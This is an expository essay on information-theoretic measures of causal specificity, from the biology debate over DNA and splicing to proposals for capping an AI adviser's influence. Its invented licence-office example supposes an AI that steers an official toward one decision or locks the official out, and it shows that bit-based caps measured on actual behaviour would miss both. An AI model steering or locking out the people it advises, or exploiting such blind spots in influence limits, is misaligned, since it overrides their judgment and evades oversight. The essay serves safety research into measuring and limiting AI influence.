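# Measuring causal specificity to limit an AI's influence on people and institutions

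## The question, the basic tools and a worked example

Causal specificity is the degree to which the value of a cause determines which effect follows. The floor buttons of a lift are highly specific because each one sends the lift to a different floor. The emergency stop matters a lot but has low specificity, because it can only halt the lift or let it run. In *Measuring Causal Specificity*, Griffiths, Pocheville, Calcott and colleagues (2015) proposed measuring specificity in bits, the unit of information theory, and tried the measure on DNA and other factors in a simple model of how cells make messenger RNA. Closely related mathematics is used to measure the strength of a cause, the power an agent has over its surroundings, and what people can still achieve. Some AI safety researchers now use such measures to describe how much influence an AI has over people, and the measures could also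 be used to cap that influence.

A limit on an AI adviser's influence cannot be zero, because an adviser that never affects a decision is useless. The limit therefore has to distinguish between kinds or amounts of influence. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that much of the influence AI systems have on people is harmless or even beneficial, and that efforts to minimise manipulation could make the systems less useful, for instance as teaching tools. The size of an effect alone is a poor guide to whether the influence is harmful. In one experiment the report lists, short conversations with an AI lowered people's belief in conspiracy theories by 16.5 percentage points. In another, AI-written political propaganda moved its readers by 21.2 points. The experiments measured different things, so the figures are not strictly comparable.

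Being able to ignore advice is not enough either. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, argues that people can be free to ignore advice in any single exchange and still come to rely on it over many. Oberman gives the example of a driver who asks an assistant for directions, stops checking them because they are usually right, and a year later cannot find the way alone, even though the driver's goals have not changed.

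Measuring an AI's influence in bits would put very different decisions on one scale, so that a yes-or-no ruling could be compared with a choice among a thousand budgets. It also wouldn't require agreement on what good advice looks like, because information theory measures information without regard to its meaning. Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, the founding paper of the field, set meaning aside as "irrelevant to the engineering problem". Leaving out meaning is also the main reason to doubt the measure's usefulness. Illegitimate influence is, roughly, influence that bypasses or overrides a person's or institution's own judgment or authority, though researchers dispute exactly what that requires. If the wrong lies in how an AI influences someone, or to what end, the number of bits may be the same for good advice and bad.

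### Causes and interventions

A causal model starts from variables, which are quantities that can take different values. Its graph has an arrow from one variable to another wherever the first directly causes the second. Whether a cause counts as direct depends on which variables the modeller includes.

In *Causal Entropy and Information Gain for Measuring Causal Control*, Simoes, Dastani and van Ommen (2023) describe an ice-cream shop whose daily sales are low, medium or high. Warm weather, which occurs on half of all days, raises sales by one step. Advertising, which the shop does on one day in four, also raises sales by one step. Warm weather also leads people to wear shorts. The causal graph has arrows from weather to sales, from advertising to sales and from weather to shorts, but none from shorts to sales. Weather is a confounder, a common cause that makes sales and shorts-wearing vary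 together.

Someone who only watches the shop will find shorts a good guide to sales. On days when few people wear shorts, sales are low with probability 0.75, compared with 0.375 over all days. If the owner got everyone to wear long trousers, the weather wouldn't change, so the probability of low sales would be 0.375, the same as over all days.

The owner in this story performs an intervention, which sets a variable to a value from outside so that its usual causes no longer determine it. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes this as do(C = c). P(E | do(C = c)) is the probability of an effect E when someone sets C to c, whereas P(E | C = c) is its probability when someone only observes that C equals c. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) explains that an intervention breaks the arrows that point into the variable on the graph and leaves the rest of the model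 unchanged.

An intervention must also affect the outcome only through the variable in question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes an experimenter who gives patients a drug that does nothing. The patients recover better anyway because of a placebo effect, and a careless reader of the results would credit the drug. Similarly, an experimenter could test how an AI's recommendation affects an official by swapping it for another, but if the official noticed the swap, suspicion would also affect the decision.

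The probabilities P(E | do(C = c)) form a table with one row for each setting c. This table is the causal channel from C to E. In information theory, a channel turns inputs into outputs with certain probabilities, and *Directed information and Pearl's causal calculus* (2011) treats interventions as channels, with the settings as inputs and the effects as outputs. In the ice-cream shop, the channel from shorts to sales has identical rows because sales are low with probability 0.375, medium with probability 0.5 and high with probability 0.125, whatever people wear. The channel from advertising to sales has two different rows. Without advertising, sales are equally likely to be low or medium, and with it they are equally likely to be medium or high.

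### Measuring in bits

Entropy measures how uncertain a variable is. If the values x of a variable X have probabilities p(x), its entropy in bits is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

Four equally likely options have an entropy of 2 bits, and two yes-or-no questions are enough to find out which one holds. Unequal odds lower the entropy because they leave less to find out. In Shannon's example, four letters with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 have an entropy of 1.75 bits. If one option is certain, the entropy is zero.

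Conditional entropy, written H(E | C), is the uncertainty about E that remains, on average, for someone who knows C. In the ice-cream shop, sales have an entropy of about 1.41 bits. Knowing whether the shop advertised that day leaves only the weather in doubt, and since warm and cold are equally likely, 1 bit remains. Knowing how many people are in shorts leaves about 0.85 bits.

Mutual information is the difference between the two:

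I(C; E) = H(E) − H(E | C).

Mutual information is the average reduction in uncertainty about one variable from learning another. Shorts provide 0.56 bits of information about sales and advertising provides 0.41, so an owner who relied on mutual information would try to change what people wear. Simoes and colleagues therefore repeat the calculation with interventions in place of observations. They take the ordinary entropy of sales and subtract the average entropy that remains after someone sets the other variable. The result is still 0.41 bits for advertising, but zero for shorts. Every measure of influence that aims to be causal replaces observations with interventions in some way.

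Mutual information also handles noise better than a simple count of errors. Shannon considers a line that carries 1,000 binary digits a second, zeros and ones in equal numbers, and garbles one digit in a hundred. The line transmits 919 bits a second, or 0.919 per digit, because the receiver does not know which digits are wrong, and that uncertainty reduces the rate by 0.081 bits per digit. Subtracting only the wrong digits would give 990 bits a second. By the same method, a receiver who ignored the line and flipped coins would get 500 bits a second, because half the guesses would be right, even though no information had been received.

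The rate depends on what the sender puts in. If nineteen digits in twenty are zeros, the same line carries about 0.24 bits per digit, and if all of them are zeros it carries nothing. Channel capacity is the largest mutual information a channel can carry, over all distributions of its input. This line's capacity is 0.919 bits per digit, which it reaches when the sender uses zeros and ones equally often. Capacity depends only on the channel. If the sender is an AI, capacity measures how much influence it could have through the channel, which may be more than the influence it does have, measured by the actual rate.

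Shannon proved that a sender with a good enough code can transmit at any rate below capacity with as few errors as desired, but not at any rate above it. This result concerns long runs of use and applies only loosely to a single decision, but capacities are still useful for comparison. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) compares the capacity of the channel from a person's actions to what happens next with log₂ N, the entropy of N equally likely goals the person might have. For four goals, this entropy is 2 bits.

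### States, actions, policies and values

Several of the measures also use terms from Markov decision processes, a standard model of choices made one after another. Oberman uses these terms to describe the adviser, and the driver in that example can illustrate them.

A state is a description of the situation that contains everything relevant to what happens next. For the driver, the state might be the car's position and the traffic on the roads ahead.

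An action is something the agent can do in a state, such as turning left. The state and the action together fix the probabilities of the next state.

A policy is a rule that gives the action to take in each state, or the probability of taking each possible action. "Always take the shortest road" and "do whatever the assistant recommends" are both policies.

The value of an action is the total reward an agent can expect from taking it now and following a given policy afterwards. Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount factor of 0.9, for example, a reward of 1 that arrives three steps from now counts as about 0.73. Value depends on the goal, so a left turn may have high value for someone going to the station and none for someone going to the airport.

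### The licence office

A small invented example lets us compare the measures on equal terms. An official in a licence office handles applications to run a food stall on the town square. For each application, the official has one of four equally likely purposes: to bring trade to the square, to keep the nights quiet, to keep the road clear, or to hold the space for another use. The four possible decisions are a full licence, a daytime licence, a licence for a different spot, or a refusal. Both lists are numbered in order, and each decision meets only the purpose with the same number. The official tells an AI the purpose, the AI recommends a decision, and the official follows the recommendation.

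In the SERVING case the AI recommends the decision that meets the purpose. In the STEERING case it always recommends option 1, the full licence, whatever the official wants. In the SCRAMBLING case it always recommends the option after the one that meets the purpose, with option 1 following option 4.

| Official's purpose | SERVING: AI recommends | STEERING: AI recommends | SCRAMBLING: AI recommends |
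|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (bring trade) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 (quiet nights) | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 (clear road) | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 4 (hold the space) | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The official gets the right decision every time under SERVING, one time in four under STEERING (by luck), and never under SCRAMBLING. SCRAMBLING is the worst on this measure, but an official who worked out its pattern could correct for it. For example, they could get a full licence issued by telling the AI that the purpose was to hold the space. Shannon calls a fixed change to a signal a distortion, and points out that a receiver can undo it if no two original signals produce the same received signal. The official can't correct for STEERING in this way, because all four purposes lead to the same recommendation.

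In the LOCKING case, the AI can make the same four recommendations, or it can shut the official out. Shutting the official out leads to a default outcome that meets none of the four purposes. For example, the application lapses and the space stays empty without anyone having reserved it. The description specifies which actions the AI can take, but not how often it takes each one. Some measures need only the list of possible actions, while others also need their frequencies.

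An official who always follows the AI is an idealisation. In an experiment reported in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), people made a forecast, saw a recommendation and could then revise. The fitted weight on the recommendation was 0.65 when it came from a company's AI and 0.55 when it came from a personal AI or a human expert. Averaging how far each person moved towards the advice gave a lower figure, about 0.4 for all three sources. A weight in a forecast is not a probability of obeying, but these people clearly kept a good part of their first opinion. In Oberman's model, a person acts as the advice directs with probability ε and otherwise does what they would have done anyway, and ε can rise with use. In the licence office example, ε is 1 from the start. Both the example and the model also assume, for simplicity, that nobody uses the advice to form a different plan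 of their own, as a driver might after guessing from a recommended turn that there is traffic ahead. These simplifications are useful because the official behaves identically in all the cases, so any difference between them must come from the AI.

As a result, if someone intervenes and sets the recommendation to 3, the official decides on 3 with probability 1, and likewise for the other options. The table for the causal channel from recommendation to decision therefore has four rows with a single 1 in each, and it is the same under SERVING, STEERING and SCRAMBLING. Under STEERING, an observer would have to intervene to discover the whole table, because the AI only ever recommends option 1 and the other three rows never come up.

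LOCKING adds a fifth row to the table, for the action that shuts the official out, so a measure based on the channel might distinguish that case. The other three cases share the same four rows, so a measure that uses only the table and a distribution over recommendations fixed in advance must give the same number to the AI that serves the official, the AI that pushes full licences and the AI that gets every case wrong. To tell them apart, a measure must also take into account the official's purpose or how the AI chooses what to recommend.

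## Causal specificity and its measurement in bits

The philosopher James Woodward illustrates causal specificity with a radio, whose tuning dial and on/off switch differ in the same way as the lift's floor buttons and emergency stop. The dial does nothing when the radio is off, so both controls are necessary, but only the dial can select a particular station.

Woodward took the underlying idea from David Lewis, who used it in *Causation As Influence* (2000) to try to define causation itself. Cases with two would-be causes made this difficult. Suppose a sergeant and a major shout "Advance!" at the same moment, and the soldiers advance. The soldiers obey the senior officer whenever orders conflict, so they advance because of the major. But they would have advanced without the major's order, since the sergeant gave the same one. Removing a cause and checking whether the effect disappears therefore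 fails to pick out the major. Lewis proposed altering each order instead of removing it. If the major had shouted "Retreat!", the soldiers would have retreated, while changing the sergeant's order would have made almost no difference.

Lewis called this pattern influence. One event influences another if a substantial range of alterations to the first, none too distant from what actually happened, would have led to a range of alterations in the second, at least some of them different from each other. Influence comes in degrees, but Lewis thought the degrees were rough because they depend on how many alterations there are, how far apart they are and how much their effects differ.

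In 2010 Woodward turned influence into a condition called INF. Woodward already had a definition of causation in terms of interventions, so INF only had to sort causes into more and less specific ones. A cause with many possible states satisfies it to the extent that each state always leads to the same effect, few states share an effect, and most of the possible effects are within reach. A cause that meets all three requirements perfectly has a one-to-one mapping to its effects. As Weber (2017), in *Causal Selection vs Causal Parity in Biology*, points out, a cause can therefore be more specific than another in two ways: by having more states that lead to different effects, or by having a mapping closer to one-to-one. (Woodward also uses "specific" in a second sense, for a cause that has few effects other than the one in question.)

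Woodward dropped Lewis's requirement that the alterations be "not too distant". INF counts any change to the cause, however large or far-fetched, and much of the later argument is about whether it should count distant ones.

### Is DNA a special kind of cause?

Philosophers of biology wanted to use causal specificity to settle a dispute about genes. To make a protein, a cell copies a stretch of DNA into RNA using the enzyme RNA polymerase. Other machinery then reads the resulting messenger RNA (mRNA) three bases at a time and strings together the matching amino acids. The cell needs all of these parts, yet biologists describe DNA and mRNA as carrying information and treat the rest as equipment for reading it. Supporters of Developmental Systems Theory object that this favours genes unfairly, because they hold that genes are causally on a par with the many other things an organism needs to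 develop.

The objection is a version of an old puzzle. When a dropped cigarette starts a forest fire, people blame the cigarette, although the oxygen in the air was just as necessary. John Stuart Mill thought there was no scientific basis for calling one factor the cause and the others mere conditions. *Causal selection in context* (2025) explains that if Mill was right, scientists' choice of which causes to cite might reflect only their preferences.

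Waters (2007), in *Causes that Make a Difference*, argued that the choice can have an objective basis. He called a cause an actual difference maker if it actually varies within a population and accounts for at least part of the variation in the effect. In a bacterium, gene sequences vary and the RNA copies vary accordingly, while the polymerase is the same throughout. Changing the polymerase would affect the RNA too, but since it doesn't vary, it is only a potential difference maker.

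After copying a gene into RNA, animal and plant cells cut out pieces of the RNA and can join the rest in more than one way, a process called alternative splicing. One gene can therefore produce several proteins, and the molecules that control the splicing are actual difference makers alongside the DNA. Waters argued that DNA is still the more specific of the two, but in 2007 nobody could check this because there was no agreed way to measure how specific a cause was.

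### The measure

Griffiths and colleagues supplied one in *Measuring Causal Specificity*. Suppose someone sets the cause C by intervention, choosing among its settings at random. The probabilities of the different choices make up the intervention distribution. The specificity of C for the effect E is the mutual information between the intervention and the effect:

I(do(C); E) = H(E) − H(E | do(C)).

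H(E) is the uncertainty about the effect for someone who knows how the settings are chosen but not which one came up. H(E | do(C)) is the average uncertainty that remains once they know the setting. Both terms come from the interventions, so their difference can't be negative. Simoes and colleagues' calculation for the ice-cream shop instead started from the entropy of sales on ordinary days.

Four small radios show how the measure behaves. In each of them, all settings of the dial are equally likely.

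| Radio | Specificity (bits) | Uncertainty about the station, given the setting (bits) | Uncertainty about the setting, given the station (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two settings, each with its own station | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Four settings, each with its own station | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Four settings, two for each of two stations | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Four settings and four stations, but a worn dial gives the right station half the time and the next one along otherwise | 1 | 1 | 1 |

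Doubling the number of working settings from two to four adds one bit, which fits the intuition that a dial with more stations offers finer control. The worn dial plays as many different stations as the good one, but 1 of its 2 bits of variation comes from the wear rather than the setting, and the subtraction removes that bit.

Three of the four radios score 1 bit for different reasons, which the two conditional entropies in the last columns show. Uncertainty about the station, given the setting, means that one setting can have several effects. Uncertainty about the setting, given the station, means that several settings share an effect, so some movements of the dial make no difference. Both entropies are zero only when the mapping is one-to-one. A single score in bits does not separate the two kinds of specificity that Weber distinguished, so judging how close a cause comes to Woodward's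 ideal also requires the conditional entropies. The genetic code resembles the third radio because several triplets of bases stand for the same amino acid. An mRNA sequence therefore determines the protein, but different mRNA sequences can produce the same protein.

### How the probabilities change the ranking

Griffiths and colleagues then compared DNA with RNA polymerase in a simple model of mRNA production. Suppose the DNA has one of four equally likely sequences, and the polymerase is either present or absent. The cell makes the RNA that matches the DNA if the polymerase is present, and no RNA if it is absent.

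When the polymerase is equally likely to be present or absent, it and the sequence are equally specific causes. The polymerase determines whether there is any RNA, and a yes-or-no outcome with even odds carries 1 bit. The sequence determines which of four RNAs appears. That would carry 2 bits if the polymerase were always present, but half the time there is no RNA and the sequence makes no difference, so its specificity is also 1 bit.

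More generally, if the polymerase is present with probability p, the sequence scores 2p bits and the polymerase scores the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability p.

| Probability that the polymerase is present | DNA sequence (bits) | Polymerase (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.90 | 1.80 | 0.47 |
| 0.99 | 1.98 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 0 |

The chemistry is the same in every row, but changing the probabilities turns the polymerase from the more specific cause into one with no specificity. Griffiths and colleagues concluded that the specificity of a cause is not well defined without a probability distribution over its states. Real cells are near the bottom of the table, since working cells nearly always have polymerase. That gives some support to the biologists' habit of crediting the DNA, but it depends on using the probabilities found in real cells,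 and one could use others.

### Which variation should count?

Griffiths and colleagues considered three ways to decide which variation in a cause to count. The first counts every value the cause could take and treats them all as equally likely, which is how they quantified Woodward's INF. The second uses the values and frequencies found in a real population, which is how they interpreted Waters. The third counts only biologically normal variation, as Weber first proposed in 2013.

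They used actual variation to test Waters's claim that DNA is more specific than splicing, and the results counted against it. The fruit fly gene Dscam encodes a protein on the surface of neurons, and splicing can turn its RNA into 38,016 different versions. All the neurons in one fly's brain have the same Dscam sequence, so within that brain the DNA makes no difference to which version a neuron produces.

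| Proteins compared | Genes | Splice variants per gene | DNA (bits) | Splicing (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dscam in a fly's brain | 1 | 38,016 | 0 | 15.2 |
| Human counterparts of Dscam | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1.6 |
| Vertebrate cell adhesion molecules | about 100 | about 150 | 6.6 | 7.2 |

Splicing comes out ahead in all three cases, though not by much in the last two.

Weber replied in *Which Kind of Causal Specificity Matters Biologically?* (2017) that these figures don't describe actual variation. Because they lacked data, Griffiths and colleagues had treated all the splice variants as equally common, which is very unlikely to be true. If 99% of a fly's neurons made one version of the Dscam protein and the other 38,015 versions shared the remaining 1%, the specificity of splicing would be about 0.23 bits instead of 15.2.

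Weber's main objection is that a cause's score depends too heavily on the population, and better data wouldn't remove it. The cells that develop into red blood cells can reach a stage at which they make only haemoglobin. Among such cells the mRNA hardly varies and scores about zero, although it does the same job as in any other cell. Nirenberg and Matthaei's experiment, which helped to crack the genetic code, used an artificial RNA made of a single repeated base, so that RNA didn't vary at all. Waters can answer that if all cells were like this, nobody would think of genes as a program. *How Biological Technology Should Inform the Causal Selection Debate* rejects the laboratory case as a counterexample, arguing that genes often vary in populations outside the lab. Both answers rely on variation outside the cells in question, so they don't settle how broadly to define the population.

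Weber (2017) also argues, in *Causal Specificity, Biological Possibility and Non-parity about Genetic Causes*, that the test misrepresents Waters's view. On Weber's reading, Waters required a cause to vary in the actual population, but judged its specificity over all the values it could take, including ones that no member of the population has. The fly's DNA would still not count as a cause of the differences between neurons, because it doesn't vary between them. But where DNA does vary, its specificity would be judged over all the sequences it might have had.

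Counting every possible value has the opposite fault, because it includes what Weber calls "mad" cases. For example, molecules called transfer RNAs match each triplet of bases to an amino acid. Swapping a cell's transfer RNAs after every step of protein-building is physically possible, though no cell does it. Someone who could do this could make any protein from any mRNA, and transfer RNA would then be about as specific a cause as DNA.

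Weber proposes counting only the changes that biologically normal interventions could bring about. To qualify, an intervention must make a change that natural processes, such as spontaneous mutation, could also have produced, and the organism must be able to survive it. Replacing one letter in a gene usually qualifies, but rewriting the genetic code at every step meets neither condition.

Weber then repeats the comparison with splicing. An average gene can specify a protein of 333 amino acids. With 20 options at each position, there are 20³³³ possible proteins, or about 1,440 bits. Almost none of these will ever exist, so Weber allows only two changed amino acids, which mutation could produce within a few generations. There are 55,278 ways to pick two positions out of 333 and 400 ways to fill them. This gives about 22 million possible proteins, or 24.4 bits, compared with 15.2 bits for splicing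 in the fly.

The figure of 24.4 bits is somewhat high. Changing one base in a triplet gives only nine other triplets, so a single mutation can turn an amino acid into at most nine of the other 19. This lowers the figure to no more than 22.1 bits. The conclusion still holds, because even with only one alternative at each position, the choice of positions would contribute 15.8 bits.

Griffiths and colleagues had anticipated this kind of argument. They argued that splicing machinery evolves too, so anyone who counts potential mutations must also count potential changes in splicing. Weber accepts that both causes must meet the same standard but denies that splicing could vary much more than it already does. The machinery cuts RNA at particular signals in the sequence, and a given gene is very unlikely to contain a second full set of signals that altered machinery could use. Changing the machinery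 while keeping the gene fixed would therefore mostly stop splicing altogether.

A harder problem with Weber's figure is that it treats all 22 million double mutants as equally likely and ignores the unmutated gene. In a real population over a few generations, most copies of a gene would be unmutated, and a measure that accounted for this would be much lower. Weber later explicitly set the probabilities aside and compared causes only by how many different effects they can produce. That comparison is reasonable, but it means that "normal" in Weber's sense determines which values to include and doesn't determine how much weight each should get.

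The measure did not settle whether DNA is special, but it showed that the answer depends on which differences are being explained. Splicing is the more specific cause of the differences between neurons in one fly, while DNA is the more specific cause of the differences that mutation could introduce over a few generations. Stotz and Griffiths (2017), in *Biological Information, causality and specificity*, conclude that specificity in living things is spread over many kinds of molecules and processes, not just DNA and RNA. Weber would agree that other molecules have some specificity, and disputes only how much of that specificity counts.

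### Scoring the licence office

The official in the licence office always follows the AI's recommendation, so the specificity of the recommendation for the decision equals the entropy of the recommendations, under whichever distribution one chooses.

| Case | All four recommendations equally likely (bits) | Recommendations as the AI actually makes them (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| SERVING | 2 | 2 |
| STEERING | 2 | 0 |
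| SCRAMBLING | 2 | 2 |

With equal probabilities, the three cases score the same because they share one causal channel. With actual frequencies, STEERING scores zero because the AI's advice never varies, so differences in advice can't explain differences between decisions. The DNA in the fly's brain scored zero for the same reason.

This would be a serious defect in a safety rule. The more consistently an AI pushes one outcome, the lower its score, so a rule that capped influence at 1 bit, measured on actual behaviour, would allow STEERING and block SERVING. An AI that recommended a full licence nine times in ten and spread the rest evenly over the other options would score 0.63 bits, so the rule would allow it too.

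Actual variation measures how much of the variation in decisions comes from variation in the advice. The zero is still correct by that measure, because the decisions don't vary under STEERING. But the licence office needs to know how its decisions compare with the ones it would have made without the AI or with a different AI, and the record of STEERING's recommendations doesn't include that comparison.

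The LOCKING case shows a related problem. The cause is whether the AI shuts the official out, and the effect is what happens to the application. An application lapses if and only if the AI shuts the official out, so the specificity of the lock is the entropy of a yes-or-no event. If the AI uses the lock on 1% of applications, the specificity is about 0.08 bits, whatever the AI recommends on the rest. The polymerase had the same specificity when it was missing 1% of the time, because both causes have only two possible values and almost always take the same one.

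The score is low because it is an average. In the 1% of applications where the AI uses the lock, learning that it did gives someone predicting the outcome 6.6 bits of information. In the other 99%, learning that it didn't gives about 0.01 bits, and these cases dominate the average. An AI that locked the official out half the time would score 1 bit, and one that always or never did so would score zero.

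The average also does not reflect how bad or how lasting the effect is. If the lock were permanent and each application had a 1% chance of triggering it, the official would more likely than not have lost control by the 69th application. The figure for each application up to that point would still be 0.08 bits.

A mechanism for overriding someone's choices can matter even if it is never used. Lewis discusses a thought experiment by Harry Frankfurt in which a neuroscientist wants a man called Jones to behave in a certain way. She reads his brain, predicts that he will do so of his own accord, and does nothing. If she had predicted otherwise, she would have taken control of his brain. Jones's behaviour is his own, but no change in his initial state of mind would have led to different behaviour, so that state has zero specificity for what he does. The neuroscientist's interventions also score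 zero on actual variation, because she never intervenes. An AI that would shut the official out only if the official were about to refuse a licence could look just as harmless if the official happened to want to grant every licence.

### What would count as normal for an AI?

Neither extreme looks suitable for a limit on an AI. Counting only the actual variation in the AI's outputs misses constant steering and almost misses the rare lock. Counting every output the AI could conceivably produce includes counterparts of Weber's mad cases, such as an AI that changes its recommendation with the number of letters in the applicant's name. Weber's middle course, which counts what could normally happen whether or not it has happened yet, seems attractive, but it is hard to say what is normal for a system that has no biology.

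Changes to the AI itself are a better counterpart to mutation than the more obvious candidate, ordinary variation in what the AI receives, such as different applications, different officials or rewordings of the same request. Varying these inputs doesn't help with STEERING, which gives the same advice whatever the official wants. But developers retrain their systems, and the businesses that use those systems rewrite the instructions. If editing one line would make the AI push refusals instead of full licences, there is a good case for counting both recommendations as normal. Weighted equally, the two would give a score of 1 bit. If similar edits could make the AI push any of the four options, the score would be 2 bits, again with equal weights.

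Weber's later version of the idea suggests a way to make this more exact. It replaces the line between normal and abnormal with degrees of biological possibility. A change is more possible the fewer steps it takes, much as the distance between two words can be measured by the number of letters that have to change. Producing the double mutants by changing DNA takes two steps. Producing them through transfer RNA would take at least four, all of them harder, because the original molecules would have to be restored after each change. For an AI, a tester could ask which recommendations are reachable within a given number of edits to its instructions, or with a given amount of retraining. The comparison is imperfect, since a small edit can change an AI's behaviour completely while a long one changes nothing, but it would replace a vague word with a test someone could run. The test would restore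 STEERING's missing score, but it would also give SERVING 2 bits, so the score would not distinguish the two.

Weber's second condition, that a biologically normal change must leave the organism alive, is a bigger problem. The equivalent for the licence office is a change that leaves the office working. Locking the official out stops the office from working, so the condition would exclude the lock from the calculation. Weber can justify the condition because biologists mostly want to explain how organisms stay alive and reproduce, and changes that stop those processes are irrelevant to that aim. But people who want to limit an AI's influence most need to count the changes that would stop the office from working.

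In an office, "normal" can also come to mean "permitted". Weber says biological normality is neither a value judgment nor statistical, but arrives at the idea through an example by Hitchcock and Knobe that depends on a rule. A department keeps pens for its administrators, but a professor takes one, and later the pens run out. People name the professor as the cause, even though the administrators took pens too, because the professor should have acted differently. If testers counted only the recommendations an AI is allowed to make, they would have to decide which influence was legitimate before measuring any of it, so they couldn't use the number of bits to decide.

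The choice may also depend on what testers can do. *Causal selection in context* argues that scientists' aims depend on the causes that existing methods can detect and control, so scientists don't fix their aims first and then discover which causes serve them. Similarly, testers who can vary only the text they send to an AI may tend to treat the behaviour they can provoke with text as the AI's normal range. If the lock depends on something else, such as how many applications are waiting, it would never appear in their figures.

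A figure in bits can still be useful, but it means very little without its intervention distribution, because the same AI can score 2 bits under one distribution and none under another. One way to avoid choosing a distribution is to use the channel's capacity. A lock then counts in full however rarely the AI uses it, but so does every far-fetched action on the list.

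## One-to-one specificity, proportionality and stability

Bourrat (2018), in *Variation of information as a measure of one-to-one causal specificity*, argues that mutual information measures one kind of specificity, the range of control a cause offers, but not the other, how closely causes and effects match one to one.

Bourrat's example is a gene that can make bacteria resistant to an antibiotic. In one strain the gene has four variants, two that give resistance and two that don't. In another strain it has only two variants, one of each kind. If all variants are equally likely, the gene carries 1 bit of information about resistance in both strains. But a biologist who swaps one variant for another at random changes resistance two times in three in the first strain and every time in the second.

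To measure the difference, Bourrat adds up the two conditional entropies, calculated under interventions on C:

VI(C; E) = H(C | E) + H(E | C).

This quantity is the variation of information. It is zero when causes and effects match one to one, and it grows as the match gets looser. The first strain works like the radio with two settings for each station, so its variation of information is 1 bit, while the second strain's is zero.

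The same calculation applies to an AI's choice of words. Suppose the AI in the licence office can phrase each of its four recommendations in two ways, all eight wordings are equally likely, and the official pays attention only to the recommendation. The wording has 3 bits of entropy, but its mutual information with the decision is still 2 bits. The variation of information is 1 bit, which comes from differences in phrasing that don't affect the decision.

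Variation of information tends to be larger for causes with more entropy, so before comparing causes, Bourrat divides it by the joint entropy H(C, E), the uncertainty about cause and effect together. The result ranges from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for no relation. It is 1/3 for the eight wordings and would be 1/2 for sixteen.

### Permissive and instructive causes

In 1924 Hans Spemann and Hilde Mangold transplanted a cluster of cells into a salamander embryo, which then developed two heads. Later experiments showed that the surrounding cells already had the ability to build the extra head, and the transplant only switched it on. Biologists had first supposed that the transplanted cells sent instructions for building the head. They call a cause that switches on an existing ability permissive, and a cause that supplies the content instructive. In the biologist Scott Gilbert's example of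 a textbook, reviewers who persuade the author to change a chapter are instructive, while the publisher and printer, without whom nobody could read the book, are permissive.

Woodward suggested that permissive causes are less specific than instructive ones. Calcott (2017) tested this in *Causal specificity and the instructive–permissive distinction*, using a model in which a ball drops through one of two slots, bounces off pins and lands in one of four buckets. With one layout of the pins, the first slot always leads to bucket 2 and the second to bucket 3. With another, the first slot leads to bucket 1 or 2 with equal odds, and the second to bucket 3 or 4. The slots have a specificity of 1 bit in both layouts, but the choice of slot determines the bucket only in the first. Calcott calls a cause precise if each setting leads to a single effect, so that H(E | C) is zero.

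Calcott considers the slots a permissive cause when the pins make them precise, and the pins the instructive cause because they determine how the slots relate to the buckets. He simulated 3,306,664 layouts, which produced 5,683 different relations between slots and buckets. The pins score 0.26 bits as a cause of where the ball lands, less than the 0.67 bits for the slots, but 8.2 bits as a cause of the relation between slots and buckets.

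Bourrat (2019), in *On Calcott’s permissive and instructive cause distinction*, objects that precision is only half of the one-to-one match that Woodward had already described. Bourrat compares the causes of an effect by their mutual information with it and by how close each comes to matching it one-to-one. A cause is instructive if it has more mutual information and a closer match than the other causes, and permissive if it has less mutual information and a looser match. The two measures can disagree. If a radio is on half the time, a dial with eight stations has 1.5 bits of mutual information against 1 bit for the on/off switch, but its match is slightly looser (0.625 against 0.6, where higher is looser). The dial is instructive on both measures only when it has ten or more stations.

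Calcott, in *Further Clarification on Permissive and Instructive Causes*, replies that there is no good reason to combine the two measures. DNA has an enormous range, but many sequences have the same effect, so DNA might not count as instructive by Bourrat's test. In *Being Precise about Precision and One-to-One Specificity*, Bourrat maintains that precision and one-to-one specificity don't differ in any way that matters to Calcott's analysis.

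Both accounts can separate an AI that enables a decision from one that dictates its content. Suppose an AI passes on 90% of applications at random and holds back the rest, and an official alone decides on those that arrive. The AI's choice scores 0.47 bits and the official's purpose scores 1.8 bits. The official's purpose also matches the outcome more closely (0.27 against 0.79, where lower is closer). By Bourrat's test, the AI is therefore permissive and the purpose instructive.

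Calcott's approach shows how much more an adviser could control than a gatekeeper. With four purposes and four decisions, an AI adviser could follow any of 4⁴ = 256 rules for turning purposes into recommendations. If all the rules are equally likely, the choice of rule scores 8 bits as a cause of the relation between purpose and decision. The gatekeeper scores at most 1 bit, because it can only leave the official's own rule in place or block it. SERVING and STEERING are both among the 256 rules, so a high score shows only that whoever sets the rule could dictate decisions.

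A permissive cause can also control the content of an outcome. Suppose the AI gatekeeper passes on only the applications for which the official would grant a full licence. Every licence the office issues is then a full licence, even though the AI never recommends anything. The gate opens for a quarter of applications and scores 0.81 bits, the same as a gate that opens at random for a quarter of them. The score doesn't reflect the AI's control because setting the gate by intervention breaks the link between the gate and what the official intends to grant, and the AI controls the outcome through that link.

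### Proportionality

A cause is proportional to its effect if it is described at the right level of detail. In an example by the philosopher Stephen Yablo, a pigeon that has learned to peck at red things pecks at a scarlet one. "It pecked because the thing was scarlet" is too detailed, since the pigeon would have pecked at any other shade of red. When an AI influences someone, the cause could be described as the exact wording of a message, the recommendation in it, or the fact that the AI replied at all.

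As Bourrat summarises their rule, Pocheville, Griffiths and Stotz (2017) proposed choosing the grouping of the cause's values that makes the cause's entropy as low as possible while keeping its mutual information with the effect as high as possible. Grouping the eight wordings into four recommendations lowers the entropy from 3 bits to 2 and loses no information about the decision. Grouping them further, into "grant some licence" and "refuse", would leave only 0.81 bits of information about the decision, so under this rule we keep the four recommendations.

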